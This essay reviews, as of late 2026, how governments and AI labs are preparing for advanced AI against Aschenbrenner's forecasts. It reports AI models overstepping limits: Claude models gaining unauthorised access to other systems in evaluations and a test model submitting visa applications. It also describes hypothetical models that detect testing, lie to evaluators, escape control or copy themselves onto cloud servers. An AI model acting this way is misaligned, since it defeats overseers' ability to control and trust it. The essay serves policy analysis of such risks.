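The losses are more useful as evidence about the insiders than about AGI. They have no bearing on whether a crack team exists, and a fall in chip shares over a few weeks is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. The market recovered soon after Aschenbrenner sold, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The Free Press accuses him of "going full Kelly", Wall Street slang for chasing the highest return with no regard for the risk of loss. The name comes from a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, provided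 the bettor knows the true odds. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the right stake is 20% of the bettor's money. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% will stake 60%, and over many such bets will lose money even though the odds are favourable.

So a person can be right about the direction of events and still do badly through overconfidence. Aschenbrenner may have had as much situational awareness as anyone, but he was not competent at managing his own fund's risks. This is one case, and it comes from finance rather than AI security. But he asks readers to take some comfort in the character and foresight of a few hundred people, and his own case is a reason to want someone checking their decisions.

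He seems to have drawn a similar lesson about the fund. In his November 2026 letter to investors, Dina reports, he said he was hiring an experienced chief risk officer, and the fund has stopped borrowing for now. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. His new rule for the fund is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". Readers who wanted a halt in 2024 were asking for much the same rule for superintelligence, although a country can't stop building AI as freely as a fund can stop borrowing, because it has to worry about what its rivals will do.

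## Who was handling AGI in 2024, and who is handling it in late 2026?

In June 2024 the best public candidates for a crack team were two small government offices. Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and in May 2024 the government said the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Congress had allowed the American institute up to $10 million.

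Some people at the institutes understood what Aschenbrenner was worried about. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently become head of AI safety at the American institute. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites his view that there was a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. He was surely one of the few hundred people with situational awareness, and he already worked for a government. But the labs decided whether to show the institutes their models, and neither institute could block a release. Aschenbrenner also had little faith in NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute, complaining that "NIST takes years and they figure out what the expert consensus is" (quoted in Dubach).

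The labs had far more money and talent, and their chiefs, unlike their safety teams, could halt a model without asking anyone. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

### Three imagined emergencies

In July 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would cope with an AI emergency, using three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a company uses its newest model to speed up its AI research tenfold. The model can detect when the company is testing it, and the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it lied. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. The company then loses control of the model.

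In the second scenario, a lab does stop to work on safeguards, but a foreign state steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. The company has tested its safeguards, but within months someone finds a cheap way round them.

Wasil and colleagues then asked whether officials would hear of the danger, whether anyone would pass the news to the right person, and whether the government could act in time. They found gaps at every step. An executive order from President Biden required developers to report their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. But it did not require them to run any tests, or to report a dangerous ability they noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who heard of the problem might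 not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even one who did would have had little to work from, since the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

This was a thought experiment, and real officials might have improvised better than the imaginary ones. But its recommendations include a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency, inspectors stationed at the labs, an office to write emergency plans, and regular drills. A government with a crack team would already have had most of these. Aschenbrenner's claim was therefore close to right when he made it. Nobody had publicly brought together the people at the labs and institutes who understood the problem and the people elsewhere who had authority.

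### Washington in late 2026

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The agreements are voluntary, as access was in 2024. The federal government has lost some authority since then, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties that Wasil and colleagues had thought too weak, although California passed its own reporting law later that year.

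On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gives the government early access to new models, again only if the developer agrees. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough for the order to cover, and developers can give officials up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Trump had postponed the order for two weeks because he worried that it would stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

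Meanwhile, AI labs were publicly reporting failures of their own controls. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, executives of six AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: controls on each model during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

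Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

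The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders also warned the labs that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

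The rest is still only planned. Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and similar trouble to the government, and the task force has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may instead let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton, a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, would be familiar with this approach because American stockbrokers already have such a body.

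The Super Intelligence Force has far more authority than the 2024 institutes did, but it is harder to judge how well it understands AI. None of its four leaders is an AI researcher, and they have other large jobs. Leslie Groves was not a physicist either when he ran the Manhattan Project, but he had physicists working on the bomb full-time, whereas the task force has so far announced a report by advisers. It could become a crack team, but a charter, a warning and a commissioned report are not enough to show that it is one.

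### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps this month. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

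That legal question matters a great deal for Aschenbrenner's scenario, because the danger there begins when a lab uses its models for AI research, possibly long before it sells them. The Commission can keep a product out of Europe, but it has much less power over what an American company does with an unreleased model in an American data centre.

Britain still has its institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. As of 5 December, both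 plans were less than a week old, so there is little to assess.

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. Wasil and colleagues had recommended a similar channel because a warning about a runaway or stolen model might have to reach another government within hours. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It is not publicly known whether either country has used the channel.

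### Could they cope with an emergency?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments are still preparing in the wrong way, by ranking threats by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the worst on the list. This approach works badly when experts disagree wildly about the odds. Britain's main risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Influenza topped the British risk register for twelve years, but the plans for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread covid.

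They would rather ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the model down? In Washington, Michael's reporting system might help the government notice, provided the lab itself does. The task force could settle which agency takes charge. The power to order a shutdown may need new legislation, which the task force did not discuss at its first meeting.

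Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They judged that existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for the other two. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each capability ready, it would have all 12 ready about 28% of the time.

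The team considers its findings tentative. It had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating itself. But loss of control is the emergency Aschenbrenner's readers worry about most, and existing institutions offer the least help with it because no government has dealt with anything like it.

### Inside the labs

In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, which Dubach calls the successor to Superalignment. Anthropic has moved furthest toward caution. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier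 model for research on making AI more capable.

This decision is a real sacrifice by people who understand the technology, but it may gain the world little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks. Most of the progress would presumably happen anyway, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals, over whose training runs it has very little authority, have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but even ten times the effect would be less than a month.

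### Is it still only a few hundred people?

Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay cited an estimate of about 300 technical AI safety researchers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the nearest later equivalent, lists organisations and estimates the staff of each. It gives a total of about 600 technical researchers in September 2025, plus another 500 people in governance and other non-technical work. The earlier 300 covered only technical researchers, so the technical field roughly doubled in about two and a half years. It has probably grown since, but it is still small.

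These job counts don't directly test Aschenbrenner's claim that a "few hundred" people grasp the whole situation, and no survey measures how many do. But if McAleese is roughly right, more than a thousand people were working on AI safety and governance by 2025, and most of them had presumably thought about what happens if AGI arrives soon. Lab researchers who do other work would add to the total. Aschenbrenner's figure was already doubtful in 2024 and is very hard to defend now.

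Heads of government now talk about superintelligence too, but in Washington the word has become less informative. On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", so the term now officially covers even an agency's spam filter. When he announced the task force, he wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This shows that he thinks AI is important, but not that he expects AI systems to take over AI research or has considered what he would do if a lab told him that they had.

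Burnham came closer when he warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. In Aschenbrenner's argument, this step leads from AGI to superintelligence. But a leader who thought that point was months away would hardly rely on a compact to be negotiated in 2027. Perhaps Burnham thinks it is further off, or that Britain, where few of the largest models are trained, can do little without other countries. Either way, a speech is weaker evidence of understanding than a decision that requires a sacrifice, and few governments have yet made such a decision.

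### Has the state taken over?

Aschenbrenner does not expect The Project until 2027 or 2028, so his forecast could still come true. Dubach calls the political verdict in his scorecard provisional for that reason. He updated the scorecard in August 2026, using evidence up to 21 May. By that date the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI. The government had loosened its controls on chip exports, although Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten them. Dubach gives him partial credit for growing ties between the labs and the military, including a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic, and for a November 2025 order on AI for science that used the language of the Manhattan Project.

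Another scorecard, from March 2026, is largely the work of Claude, an AI model. Its compiler had Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web and twice had Google's Gemini look for flaws. The first version had little on the rivalry with China, which the case for The Project largely depends on, so the compiler added a section on it after a reader objected. A live scorecard that this one inspired lists The Project as still open.

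The June order, the accord and the task force all came after the evidence in the two dated scorecards, and they bring the government closer to the labs than either scorecard shows. They are not a takeover, because the companies still own the models, pay for the computers and decide what to train. But Aschenbrenner has said he would accept arrangements like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and by that standard his forecast looks more plausible than it did in May. The diplomacy has been further from what he wanted, since Washington has opened a dialogue with Beijing before forming an alliance of democracies.

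All of this rests on public evidence, which can't rule out a secret programme. As in 2024, a small planning group would be much easier to hide than a frontier training run. The June order makes such a group a little more likely, because it gives the NSA a central role and lets officials examine models under confidentiality rules before the public knows they exist. The government may therefore understand more than it has said publicly.
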